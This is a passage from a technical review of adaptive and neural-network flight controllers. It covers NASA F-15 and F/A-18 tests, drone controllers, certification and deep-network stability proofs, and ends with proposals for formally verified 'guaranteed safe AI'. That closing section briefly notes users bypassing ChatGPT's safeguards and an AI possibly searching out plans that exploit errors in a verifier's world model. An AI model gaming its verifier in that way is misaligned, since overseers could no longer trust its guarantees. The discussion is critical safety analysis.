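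Dydek and colleagues conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely. The simulation can't support so broad a conclusion. It modeled a lasting loss of most of one control surface, whereas Thompson and Welsh report noise that lowered the gains and disconnected the actuators for about five seconds. Dydek and colleagues say that no recorded data from the flight were available and that they worked from radio transcripts, but Thompson and Welsh's paper includes a time history of the flight with the pitch gain and the position of a tail actuator.

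The failure they chose also suits the new design, which treats lost effectiveness as one of its unknown parameters. Their actuator model limits how far the control surfaces can move, whereas in the accident the surfaces were already moving as fast as they could. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, so the simulation could not reproduce the high-gain oscillation in the sequence that destroyed the real one.

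The new controller also had better conventional feedback, with more measurements, integral action and gains designed for ten points along the planned flight path. The paper reports no run with this fixed part alone, which would have shown how much the adaptation contributed. The proof relies on linearising the aircraft's motion around the planned trajectory, and a spinning aircraft is far from that trajectory. The journal version, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010), is worded more cautiously, and its abstract describes how events "might have led" to the crash.

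### Neural networks on the F-15

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System put neural networks into the control loop of a piloted F-15. It was meant to help a pilot control a damaged aircraft without any input identifying the failure. Flights with the second version, Gen2, began in early 2006, and NASA (2009) dates the F-15's last flight to 30 January 2009.

The basic controller inverted a simplified model of the aircraft to find the surface movements that would produce the desired motion, and ordinary feedback corrected the remaining error. Three networks added corrections in pitch, roll and yaw. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) lists their inputs, which had only 23 weights in total. The engineers had removed the products between inputs that such networks normally contain, so each network was just a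 weighted sum of its inputs. Many of the weights acted as adjustments to ordinary feedback gains. Because the networks could represent only linear functions of their inputs, the approximation theorem in (17) has little bearing on them.

Unlike the MH-96, this design had a Lyapunov proof that the tracking error and the weights stay bounded, which Burken, Hanson and colleagues cite in *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*. The update law was of the familiar type, with e-modification as its leak. In the aircraft, however, signals took 50 to 63 milliseconds to pass between the network and the flight computer, a delay that line (1) excludes.

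For one set of tests, software froze the left stabilator, one of the two tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. Pulling the stick back then produced half the normal pitching force and more roll than pitch. Two pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and used the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best, to rate how precisely they could hold position. With no failure, both gave a 2.

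| Stabilator frozen at | Pilot A, no learning | Pilot A, learning | Pilot B, no learning | Pilot B, learning (pitch / roll) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its normal position | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 / 7 |
| −2 degrees | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 / 7 |
| −4 degrees | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 / 4 |

Pilot A's rating improved from 5 to 3 between two flights with the same failure and without the network, because the pilot had learned to fly the damaged aircraft. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes had expected the failure to be much harder to handle, which would have given the network more room to help.

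Burken and colleagues summarise the first row as an average rating of 4 without learning and 5 with it. Those figures match the averages of 5, 3 and 4 without learning and of 3 and 7 with it, so the comparison depends on the 7, Pilot B's rating for roll. With Pilot B's pitch rating instead, the average with learning would be 3.5. They say that a definitive verdict would need more ratings.

### Why the F-15 oscillated in roll

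The three frozen positions should have felt almost the same once the aircraft was back in balance. With the network learning, however, Pilot B had roll oscillations in two of the three cases, while Pilot A had none. The network had learned different weights on different flights, partly because the pilots moved the stick differently.

To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a linear model and held them constant. One weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch controller, was mainly responsible. It reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. In the model, raising the magnitude of another weight from 0.15 to 0.5 restored a normal roll response, and the update law should have been able to make that change during the flight.

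A dead zone stopped the learning when errors were below a set threshold. The engineers had set the thresholds at 120 per cent of the errors seen in simulations of a healthy aircraft. During the formation task, the roll errors stayed below the threshold even while the aircraft oscillated, so the weight hardly changed. In one of the pitch channels, a limit on the weights also stopped learning that might have improved tracking. An ultimate bound guarantees only that the error stays small, and Pilot B rated this case a 7 even though the error did stay small.

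Burken and colleagues describe a second fault, which was that one input was the output of the ordinary feedback controller, calculated from the same error that drives learning. Multiplying the two gives something close to the square of the error, so the weight tends to grow in one direction only. The delay always caused some error when the pilot moved the stick. As the weight grew, the effective gain rose and the aircraft began to oscillate, which increased the error and made the weight grow faster. Rohrs and colleagues had described a very similar sequence in 1982.

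The revised version, Gen2a, removed that input and replaced the many separate dead zones with one for each axis. It also slowed learning when the network's inputs were large, as the normalisation described earlier does, and added further weight decay. When the aircraft banked from one side to the other, the largest roll-rate error fell from about 14 degrees per second without learning to 7 with it. The average rating for formation flight with the stabilator frozen at its normal position improved to 3. Because the engineers made all the changes together, the flights do not show which one helped most.

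The networks did better when the failure affected only pitch. The F-15 had small extra wings near the nose, called canards, and software simulated failures by changing how they responded to the aircraft's angle to the airflow. Bosworth's *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* reports how much the feedback gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable. Without learning, it could fall by 46 per cent under a mild failure but only 7 per cent under the most severe one. Learning improved the stability margins, though NASA had not yet flown it with the most severe failure. The weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a margin measured at one moment might not hold a minute later.

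In *Direct Adaptive Control of Systems with Actuator Failures*, Tao and Joshi prove that tracking errors vanish after actuators fail if the remaining ones can reproduce the reference model's motion. This guarantee covers the loss of all but one actuator, whichever one remains, only if every actuator pushes the aircraft's state in the same direction. The F-15's two stabilators roll the aircraft in opposite directions, so they do not meet this condition by themselves, and the ailerons have to supply the missing roll control. Tao and Joshi warn that a more general matching condition may be hard to satisfy on real aircraft.

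### Fewer adaptive gains on the F/A-18

After the F-15 flights, NASA asked how simple an adaptive controller could be and still help. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* (Pavlock, Larson and Less) describes tests on a modified F/A-18, which ended in January 2011. Five pilots made ten research flights with three controllers, none of which contained a neural network. The simplest had one adaptive gain for pitch and one for roll. The second used the same gains with a more complex update law, and the third added another gain to each axis to handle coupling between pitch and roll.

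All three adaptive controllers tracked better than the fixed controller when software reduced the aircraft's damping. With reduced pitch damping, pilots noticed little difference between them. The most complex one consistently got better handling ratings than the other two, but in those tests it still handled worse than the healthy aircraft. When the simulated failure made roll commands disturb pitch, the extra complexity helped more, and the ratings matched those of the healthy aircraft.

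A NASA presentation on the project reports improvements similar to those on the F-15 from a much less complex design. It also mentions several ways in which pilot and controller worked against each other, and says engineers found fixes. Outside the planned tests, the pilots unexpectedly noticed small pitching motions while getting into position for an air-to-air tracking task, a phase the simulator sessions had often left out. Pavlock and colleagues recommend simulating the whole flight and using many pilots with different techniques.

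NASA then used the same F/A-18 to test the adaptive part of the autopilot for its Space Launch System rocket. According to NASA (2015), it had been the only part of the autopilot without a flight test. It multiplies the gain of a fixed controller by a factor that rises when tracking is poor and falls when unwanted oscillations appear. The principle is similar to the MH-96's, but the gain returns to its normal value when no change is needed, an aim that *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18* calls "Do no harm". VanZwieten, Gilligan and colleagues report in *In-Flight Suppression of an Unstable F/A-18 Structural Mode* that the adaptive controller suppressed an unstable vibration of the aircraft's structure.

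Missile makers have also tested adaptive controllers, on vehicles with no pilot to protect. *Adaptive Flight Control of Missiles* (Fisher and Ridgely, 2020) describes flights at Raytheon in which engineers purposely designed the baseline controller for the wrong airframe and let adaptation compensate for the mismatch. The adapted parameters converged accurately when the missile manoeuvred enough. On guided flights it hardly manoeuvred until the end, so the controller needed high learning rates. This is a practical example of the excitation problem, and it matters because the last manoeuvre decides whether the missile hits.

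### The safeguards around the learning controllers

On the F-15, the neural network ran on a single computer with no backup, so the engineers had to assume that it might send any command at all. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, list the limits that the separate, redundant flight computers enforced. In the more cautious of two settings, these included:

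| Quantity | Allowed range |
|---|---|
| Angle of attack | −4 to 12 degrees |
| Sideslip | −5 to 5 degrees |
| Roll rate | Up to 75 degrees per second either way |
| Vertical load | −1 to 2.1 g |
| Altitude | 4.6 to 10.7 km |

If any of these quantities left its range, the aircraft automatically returned to its conventional control laws. Ground controllers watched the same data.

The F/A-18 had a similar arrangement. Test flights stayed within a region of speed and altitude where even a control surface moving at full speed to its stop could not overload the airframe, and where the pilot had enough height to recover. The software disengaged the experiment if the aircraft left this region, and the pilot could disengage it at any time. A "floating limiter" also restricted how fast the experimental commands could change.

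These safeguards depend on the monitor detecting trouble in time and on the conventional backup controller being able to fly the aircraft from there, whether or not the Lyapunov proof is right or the network has learned anything useful. The tests made the backup controller's task easier, because the failures existed only in software and the "frozen" stabilator still worked. After real damage, the backup controller might be unable to fly the aircraft, and switching back to it could make matters worse.

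The limits can also interfere with the controller they protect. While a limiter restricts a command, the plant doesn't receive the input the update law was designed for, as happens when an actuator saturates. A proof that leaves out the monitor and the limiter therefore doesn't cover the full system used in flight.

Drones allow harsher tests. In 2007 the company Athena Technologies jettisoned an aileron from an unpiloted aircraft in flight. Jourdan, an engineer there, reports that the company's adaptive controller restored normal performance and landed the aircraft automatically. This is the company's own account, and a single landing is little evidence of how the controller would handle other kinds of damage.

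### Neural-Fly and drones in strong wind

Deep learning made it possible to do most of the learning before take-off. Neural-Fly, which O'Connell, Shi and colleagues presented in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022), uses 12 minutes of flight data to train a deep network that represents how wind affects a small drone. In flight the network stays fixed, and the controller adapts only a short list of coefficients â that mix the network's outputs φ. Reduced to one variable, and with the signs used in (5), the update law is

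(41) â′ = Pφe + Pφ(y − φᵀâ)/R − λâ

The first term adjusts â using the tracking error. The second compares the predicted wind force φᵀâ with a noisy measurement y, where R is the assumed strength of the noise. This second term resembles the learning from stored data in (22) but uses the current measurement. The last term is a leak. P is a matrix of learning rates that changes during flight much as in a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy data.

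The theorem guarantees that the tracking error and the coefficient error shrink exponentially to a region around zero. It relies on the leak instead of persistent excitation. The region grows with the reconstruction error, the measurement noise, the leak and how fast the ideal coefficients change, so the guarantee is weaker in gusty wind than in steady wind.

The proof assumes a bounded reference path and a bounded reconstruction error along the path the drone actually flies. The network must now be accurate across wind conditions as well as the drone's motions. O'Connell and colleagues trained the network in winds of up to 6.1 metres per second and tested it in winds of up to 12.1. In the stronger winds, the guarantee assumes that the learned functions still fit, which the training data can't establish.

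In a wind tunnel, with the wind at 12.1 metres per second, a drone using Neural-Fly followed a figure of eight with a root-mean-square error of about 9 cm. The error was about 24 cm with a conventional nonlinear controller and about 23 cm with an L1 controller. Incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which infers the disturbance from measured acceleration and has no trained network, came closest at about 11 cm. The tests are good evidence that Neural-Fly works, but its narrow lead over that method suggests that much of its advantage over the weaker controllers comes from reacting quickly to a measured force.

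Researchers from the same group at Caltech have since applied related methods to drones with failed rotors and to ground vehicles. In the ground-vehicle work, a pretrained vision model supplies information about the terrain ahead, so the basis functions depend on the camera images. A bound on the reconstruction error would also have to cover all possible images, which nobody can list in advance.

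### What aviation authorities accept

For airliners, American and European rules require any failure that could destroy the aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights can't demonstrate this directly, because reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours without a single failure. The authorities therefore rely on analysis of what can fail, tests and simulation, and evidence that the developers followed a disciplined process.

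For software, that process usually follows DO-178C, a standard that both the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) recognise. Developers write down what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code and test it. This suits a controller with fixed or scheduled gains, because engineers can test it at points across the flight envelope and expect the same response next time. Adaptive gains are difficult, according to Pavlock and colleagues, because their values are hard to predict. A test result then depends on what the aircraft did beforehand.

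The usual stability requirements raise the same problem. Designers of military aircraft commonly aim for a gain margin of 6 decibels, meaning the loop stays stable if its gain doubles or halves, and a phase margin of 45 degrees. Both measures apply to linear systems. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes could analyse the F-15 this way only by freezing its neural network's weights, and the results did not cover weights the network might learn next.

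DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, allows developers to use formal methods, including mathematical proof, as evidence in place of some tests, but it requires them to state and justify the assumptions behind each analysis. For a typical neural adaptive controller, they would have to justify a bound on ideal weights that nobody knows and a reconstruction error over a region that the aircraft might leave, which would be harder to get approved than the proof's algebra.

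Guidance on machine learning has so far concentrated on systems that stop learning before they enter service. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval. EASA followed this guidance with a formal regulatory proposal in November 2025. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety treats "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, and "learning" AI, which keeps changing, as different assurance problems. Neural-Fly falls between these two categories because its deep network is frozen but its coefficients keep adapting.

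Run-time assurance is a more promising approach for adaptive controllers, and it generalizes the F-15's arrangement. A monitor checks the complex controller and switches to a simpler, trusted one before the aircraft leaves a safe region. The standard ASTM F3269 describes how to do this. Developers then focus on showing that the monitor, the switch and the backup are reliable, even if the learning controller is not. They still have to show that the backup can recover the aircraft from every state in which the monitor might switch to it.

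Experimental and military programmes can accept other evidence for a particular vehicle. At Raytheon, Fisher and Ridgely ran many simulations with randomly varied missile properties. The fixed controller lost stability in some runs at high dynamic pressure, while the adaptive one stayed stable in all runs. Such simulations can include actuator lag, sensor errors and digital software that a Lyapunov proof leaves out, but they cover only the variations the engineers thought of.

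In 2009, Burken and colleagues put the question "How can we certify a Neural Network?" on a slide, with a note that their talk would leave some of its questions unanswered. In their November 2026 book, Emami and colleagues still list complicated design and unpredictable behaviour after unexpected failures among the obstacles to using adaptive control on piloted aircraft.

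## Deep networks adapted online and the assumptions of recent proofs

Neural-Fly's deep network was frozen in flight, so its proof could treat the network's outputs as fixed functions. Warren Dixon's group at the University of Florida adapts the weights of every layer while the machine runs, often starting from random values. The proofs still follow lines (1) to (8), but depth adds a term that no update law can cancel, and recent papers make several of their assumptions to control this term.

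### From one layer to all of them

Matsuno and Cheah trace how deep networks came to be adapted online. Sanner and Slotine's 1992 network had one layer of adjustable weights, and the 1996 robot-arm controller had two. Nguyen and Cheah later trained a deeper network one layer at a time, a method that suits only tasks the robot repeats. Sun, Greene and others updated the output layer in real time and the inner layers on a slower schedule. Le and others adapted the inner layers in real time too, within certain constraints, but gave little guidance on choosing the update laws. Patil, Le and others then derived update laws for all the layers from the Lyapunov analysis.

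Let Φ(x, Z) be the output of a network whose weights, from all layers, form one long list Z. As before, Z\* holds the ideal weights, Ẑ the current ones, and Z̃ is the difference between them. A Taylor expansion around the current weights gives

(42) Φ(x, Z\*) − Φ(x, Ẑ) = J Z̃ + R

J is the Jacobian described earlier, and R is the remainder, which contains everything the linear approximation misses. For the one-variable plant, (4) becomes

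(43) e′ = −k e + J Z̃ + R + ε(x)

so the Jacobian takes the place of the basis functions φ, and the update law follows by the same reasoning as (5):

(44) Ẑ′ = γ(Jᵀe − σẐ), with projection

The product e J Z̃ cancels in V′, as e W̃ᵀφ did. Computing J takes one backpropagation pass. The 1996 controller included a correction for products of two weight errors. The deep-network laws omit this correction and leave such products in R.

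### What the remainder does to the proof

A chain of three weights, with output w₂w₁w₀x, shows why depth matters. Its remainder R contains ŵ₂w̃₁w̃₀x, two similar terms, and w̃₂w̃₁w̃₀x. The current weights now multiply the products of two errors, so bounding R requires first bounding the weights. In a chain of ten weights whose current values all equal 2, each product of two errors has a coefficient of 2⁸, or 256.

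*LyLA-Therm* (Akbari, Patil and Dixon, 2025) uses the bound |R| ≤ ρ|Z̃|², where ρ has known constants and grows at most quadratically in |x|. This allows V′ to contain a positive term as large as ρ|e||Z̃|². The main term that can offset it is the leak's −σ|Z̃|²/2, so the proof works only while ρ|e| stays below about σ/2. A large tracking error can therefore invalidate the argument even where the network approximates f well. A stronger leak allows a larger ρ|e| but makes the network less able to learn.

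Projection is a second way to handle R. If the current and ideal weights both lie in a ball of radius Z_B, the weight error can't exceed 2Z_B and R can't exceed 4ρZ_B². One can then treat R as a bounded disturbance and outweigh it with feedback. However, the resulting guarantee is little evidence of learning, because any update law would satisfy it, even one that moved the weights at random, as long as projection confined them and the feedback was strong enough to hold the state in the region.

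### A weight bound that holds by definition

The 1996 controller required its user to supply an upper bound on the size of the ideal weights, which nobody could know. Akbari and colleagues let the designer choose a search region first, such as a ball of radius 5. Like Hart and colleagues, they then define the ideal weights as those that minimise a penalised loss within that region, so the bound holds by construction.

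Matsuno and Cheah object that the earlier design by Patil, Le and others requires prior knowledge of a convex set, which is often unavailable for an unknown system. Defining the ideal weights in this way answers part of the objection, because the designer chooses the set. However, the designer still doesn't know whether the set contains any good weights. If it doesn't, the reconstruction error ε̄ is larger, but the problem can't be detected from the proof because the theorem requires only that ε̄ exist.

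The LyLA-Therm paper also keeps the strict convexity condition, which ruined the approximation in the two-weight example. The stability proof doesn't appear to need this condition, since it would work with any constant minimiser inside the region and doesn't require the weights to converge to that minimiser.

### LyLA-Therm: adding noise to the weights

LyLA-Therm stands for Lyapunov-based Langevin Adaptive Thermodynamic controller. The Langevin equation describes a particle pushed by a steady force and jostled at random by heat. In LyLA-Therm the weights are the particle, the force is essentially (44), and the designer sets the strength of the noise through a "temperature". With the simplest choice the temperature is 9|e|², so the noise is strong when tracking is poor and fades as tracking improves. Akbari and colleagues intend the noise to make the network explore. Engineers have long added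 test signals to commands for that purpose, usually by trial and error, whereas here the Lyapunov analysis determines how the controller must compensate for the noise.

Adding random noise to p weights raises the expected squared weight error at a rate proportional to p. The controller compensates with extra feedback, ½(p + 1)γk_T·9e, where k_T scales the noise. Because the noise also rules out a bound that holds with certainty, the theorem guarantees only that, from some time onwards, the errors stay below a limit with at least a given probability.

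The test simulated an invented plant with five state variables for 30 seconds. The network had nine hidden layers of ten neurons and 995 weights in total. In the three noisy versions, the temperature depended on the tracking error alone, the error and the state, and the error and the weights, respectively.

| Update law | Tracking error | Approximation error along the path | Approximation error at 90 random points |
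|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 0.0734 | 7.26 | 5.74 |
| Noise, error only | 0.0586 | 5.77 | 5.10 |
| Noise, error and state | 0.0587 | 5.77 | 5.09 |
| Noise, error and weights | 0.0582 | 5.74 | 5.36 |

All figures are root mean squares. The noisy versions cut the tracking error by about 20 per cent, but they apparently also had stiffer feedback. With the published settings (γ = 1 and k_T = 0.03), the extra feedback term adds 134 to a gain of 100. The paper reports no run with the stiffer feedback but without noise, so one can't tell how much the noise contributed.

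The approximation errors are also large. By a rough calculation, the unknown function f has a root mean square of about 6.7 along the reference. The network without noise therefore approximated f about as poorly as a network that always outputs zero, and the networks with noise had errors perhaps a seventh smaller. Most of the tracking accuracy must have come from the feedback. Good tracking is again weak evidence of learning, a point that Patil, a co-author of LyLA-Therm, has since made about large models that learn from limited data.

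The proved limit also can't be made arbitrarily small. The leak contributes σZ_B²/2 to the constant in V′, and the guaranteed rate of decay can't exceed σ/2. The constant divided by the rate is therefore at least Z_B², so the limit on the combined tracking and weight error exceeds Z_B for any leak. The search region must contain the starting weights, and the recommended random weights have a norm of about 14 in a network of this size. For a guaranteed probability of 90 per cent, the formula then gives a limit above 44, compared with a measured tracking error below 0.1.

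The proof has a technical gap because it treats the kicks as ordinary noise that averages to zero. Near the edge of the search region, projection shrinks only the outward kicks, which leaves an average push inward. The conclusion probably still holds, because the ideal weights lie inside the region and an inward push tends to reduce the weight error. Patil's later paper deals with the edge explicitly by describing noisy learning with reflection at the boundary.

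### An adaptive transformer on a drone

Akbari, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov-based Adaptive Transformer (LyAT) for Control of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, adapt a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence and computes how much each earlier entry should count, a step called attention. Here the encoder takes in the last 20 values of the state, the reference and the tracking error. The decoder combines the encoder's output with the network's last 20 outputs to produce the network's next output. The researchers removed the layer that turns words into numbers, since the inputs are already numbers. A law like (44) updates all the weights, with no training beforehand.

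The plant model includes random disturbances whose strength may depend on the state. The network estimates a single function that combines the unknown dynamics with the corrections these disturbances require in the proof. An earlier design from the group used several networks for this.

The group flew the controller outdoors for four minutes on a Freefly Astro, a quadrotor with a maximum take-off weight of 8.7 kg. The drone followed a figure of eight 15 m long and 6 m wide at a height of 2.5 m. The error peaked at about 1.5 m, fell within ten seconds and then mostly stayed between 0.1 and 0.3 m. Its root mean square over the whole flight was 0.22 m. The heavy computation limited commands to the autopilot to about 20 a second, although the control loop was meant to run at 50 Hz.

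Few papers of this type test real hardware in real wind, as this one does. But the controller sent velocity commands, capped at 1.8 m/s, to a conventional autopilot that kept the drone in the air, and the paper reports no flight without the transformer. A simple calculation suggests that if the autopilot responded to velocity commands with a lag of half a second, the reference velocity and ordinary feedback alone would leave a root-mean-square error of about 0.13 m in still air. The measured error is larger, though it also includes the effects of wind, sensor errors and the initial transient.

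Akbari and colleagues write that the bounded error in flight validates the theorem's guarantee. The flight and the theorem are further apart than that suggests:

- The theorem needs a known input-gain matrix of full row rank, so there must be at least as many commands as state variables. The paper lists six state variables, three positions and three velocities, but the drone received three velocity commands. The condition can hold if position alone counts as the state, but then the autopilot's lag is unmodelled dynamics.
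- The transformer uses neurons that output max(0, wx), which have a kink at zero. Suppose x is 1, the current weight is −δ and the ideal weight is +δ. The Jacobian is zero, so R equals δ, while |Z̃|² is only 4δ². For small δ, no fixed multiple of |Z̃|² covers R, and the remainder bound fails. The smooth neurons used in LyLA-Therm would avoid this.
- With the flight settings (γ = 0.02, σ = 10⁻⁶ and a search region of radius 10), the existence of the theorem's set of permitted starting states requires R to stay below a millionth even for a weight error of 10. The transformer would have to be almost perfectly linear in its weights. The paper doesn't check this condition.

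Even if all the conditions held, the guarantee would be very loose. At 90 per cent probability, the formula allows a position error of more than 220 m, and the effect of the starting error fades with a time constant of over a year and a half. The measured accuracy is far better, so the evidence for the controller comes from the flight.

### An industrial robot that learns its own geometry

Matsuno and Cheah build a deep network from two-layer modules, which avoids the remainder that comes from expanding the whole network at once. Each module learns to predict the velocity of the robot's hand, using an update law similar to the 1996 one, including its correction term. The controller discards the module's output layer and passes the hidden layer's output to the next module. All the modules learn at the same time.

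They tested a network with three hidden layers of 24 neurons on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm. They trained it offline on data from around a home position, then had the arm trace a figure of eight far outside that area while the network kept learning. The plots show the tracking error falling towards a chosen tolerance of 1 mm. The paper gives no summary statistic for the error and no comparison with another controller.

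The theorem is attractive because it guarantees that the tracking error eventually enters a tolerance the user chooses, so the user knows the final bound as a number. It also needs no known set for the weights. But the switching gain k_s, which sets how hard the controller pushes when the error is outside the tolerance, must exceed a sum that involves the ideal weights. Part of that sum is a quarter of the squared norm of the output weights for each joint. When the hand is half a metre from the first joint's axis, 24 neurons with outputs between 0 and 1 need output weights of norm at least 0.10 to represent the hand's motion. This part alone requires k_s to exceed 0.0026, but the experiment used 0.001. The arm still behaved well, which is possible because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

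The modular design also makes the assumption of constant ideal weights harder to justify. A later module receives the output of earlier layers, which keep changing as they learn. The best weights for the later module would normally change with them, but the proof treats those weights as constant.

### Adapting one chosen layer

Adapting every layer takes a lot of computation and can erase what a network learned offline. Taheri, Chung and Hadaegh (2025), in *Closing the Loop Inside Neural Networks*, therefore adapt only one. They train a six-layer network to compensate for failing actuators, then randomly disturb each layer's weights in simulation and measure how the tracking error changes. For adaptation in operation, they choose the layer whose disturbance lowers the average error most, or raises it least.

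Their simulated spacecraft turns using four reaction wheels. One wheel lost 50 per cent of its effectiveness and another lost 75 per cent, for overlapping periods. Adapting the fourth layer, which the test had selected, gave a smaller error than adapting the first layer, the fifth layer or none.

In a further run, a monitoring system estimated how badly each wheel had failed. By a second theorem, such estimates reduce the guaranteed error bound if they are accurate enough. For the worse of the two wheels, the monitor estimated a 45 per cent loss when the true loss was 75 per cent. This still meets the theorem's accuracy condition, since 0.30/0.55 is about 0.55, below the limit of 0.75. Yet the poor estimate made tracking worse. The error could grow while the bound shrank because neither the original bound nor the smaller one was close to the actual error.

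The proof assumes that R is bounded, but R grows with the weight error, which is one of the quantities the theorem is meant to bound. The update law has a leak but no projection to keep the weight error bounded. The proof also treats the ideal weights as constant, although they change each time a fault begins or ends during the run.

### What eight papers of 2025 assume

The first table compares the four controllers described above.

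| | Akbari and colleagues (LyLA-Therm) | Akbari and colleagues (transformer) | Matsuno and Cheah | Taheri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region of approximation | A ball whose radius follows from the gains | The same, for the last 20 steps together | None specified | None specified |
| Known weight bound | Yes, by choice of search region | Yes, by choice of search region | No, but the gains depend on the ideal weights | No, only that a bound exists |
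| Excitation | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Input gain | Known | Known | Unknown, and learned | Known, apart from the loss in each actuator |
| Disturbance | None in the plant model | Random, with limited strength | None in the plant model | Bounded by an unknown limit |
| Does the proof keep the state in the region? | With a certain probability | With a certain probability | No | No |
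| Final bound as a number? | No | No | Yes, the user's tolerance | No |
| Test | Simulation | Outdoor flight | Industrial robot | Simulation |

Four other papers, which earlier sections discussed, each treat one of the usual assumptions differently.

| Paper | Main assumption | What it provides | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hart and colleagues | Stored data stay informative as the weights change | Weights close to the ideal ones | Simulation |
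| Makumi and colleagues | The Jacobian is persistently exciting | Weights close to the ideal ones | Simulation |
| Ogri and colleagues | Known input gain and known bounds on how the plant approaches the edge of the safe region | A state that stays in the safe region | Simulation |
| Sun and Zou | Known sign of the input gain and a known shape for the growth of f | A network region fixed in advance | None |

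These eight papers are not a random sample. Five have authors at the University of Florida, and two share a first author. They show which assumptions are still in use, but not how common each one is across the field.

### Why the assumptions are there, and which have gone

The papers justify their assumptions in different ways. Taheri and colleagues defend constant, bounded ideal weights as a "standard assumption" of adaptive control and neural approximation. Both papers by Akbari and co-workers also describe as standard the assumption that the random process has continuous solutions for at least some time. Convention is a weak reason, although a widely used assumption has at least had many chances to be challenged. Ogri and colleagues give a more specific reason for requiring a known sign. Without it, the controller can't determine which direction of command leads away from the edge of the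 safe region.

Ogri and colleagues also acknowledge that the usual argument looks circular. To guarantee safety when sensors measure only part of the state, they need a bound on the state estimation error, but such bounds usually assume that the state stays in a known compact set. They avoid this circularity by designing a control law that keeps the state in a larger set whatever the estimation error. They then calculate the error bound on that larger set and use it to keep the state inside the smaller, safe set.

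Several older assumptions have disappeared from at least some of the papers. The designer no longer has to fix the inner layers or train them beforehand, or to know ε̄ or the size of the disturbance. Matsuno and Cheah do not assume the input gain is known. LyLA-Therm and the transformer paper both derive a region for the state, which many earlier papers assumed. The argument holds only with a certain probability and under gain conditions that neither paper checks for its own test. Bounded errors never required excitation, so its absence from the first table isn't the same kind of progress.

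Other assumptions have hardly changed since the one-variable proof. All four controllers in the first table need exact measurements of whatever they control, and none of the four proofs allows for actuator limits or fast unmodelled dynamics, although the drone's commands had a speed limit. Emami and colleagues call measurable states a limiting assumption that many applications do not meet. They suggest using an observer to estimate the missing states, but this adds the assumption that any dynamics the observer can't detect are at least stable.

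## Proposals to prove general AI systems safe

Each controller described so far steers one machine that its designers can describe with an equation. Some researchers want similar guarantees for AI systems that write software, diagnose diseases or advise people. A prominent proposal is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), co-written by the machine-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio.

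These proposals start from the premise that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a human stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average would pass that test 37 per cent of the time, so even this estimate is generous. The result also stops applying if conditions change, for instance if other drivers become more aggressive around self-driving cars.

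### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model. Ideally this is a formal proof, but it can also be an upper limit on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that limit that converges with more computing time. The world model must cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of what could happen.

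The AI can remain a black box because its outputs take effect only after they pass the verifier's checks. A neural controller's proof, by contrast, depends on the exact update law.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part. World models range from none, through learned simulators and causal models that experts have audited, to models formally verified as sound simplifications of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to read. Strong guarantees require one of the top three of eleven verifier levels. The lowest of these is a search that can run for a limited time and still report how much it has not covered.

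One of their examples is a system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. Its specification would rule out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin, and its world model would relate molecular structure to disease. For each order, the AI would have to verify that the risk stays below a cautious limit.

### Can the world model be good enough?

Formal verification draws conclusions from a complete set of rules. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to such a set, so a proof applies only to a model of the world. Dickson adds that engineers have understood such limits for decades and finds it puzzling that leading advocates of the approach have mostly dismissed them.

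In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that a formal model of biological harm would take something "like a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Scientists don't yet know what all of human DNA does, and the model would also need quantum chemistry.

The strength of this objection depends on what must be proved about the DNA screener. Dalrymple and colleagues include machines that provably can't make certain pathogens among the easier early applications. If "certain pathogens" means a fixed list of sequences, the proof is mostly about software, and engineers know how to write such proofs. But a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would pass. Catching it would require the biology that Hatfield-Dodds says is missing.

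Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the general objection. They reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and they give a simple case. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step, and the verifier has proved a plan safe for n steps. Then

(45) probability that the plan is safe in reality ≥ (1 − δ)ⁿ

If δ is one in a million, a plan of a million steps is safe with a probability of at least 37 per cent. Raising this to 99.9 per cent requires a δ of about one in a billion. Establishing this smaller δ from observation with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion steps without a model error. The same arithmetic makes it impractical to prove airliners safe by flight testing.

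Those steps would also have to resemble the ones the AI will cause. An AI that searches for plans the verifier accepts may find exactly the plans that the world model is wrong about. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this danger for specifications as Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target). The danger seems to apply equally to world models.

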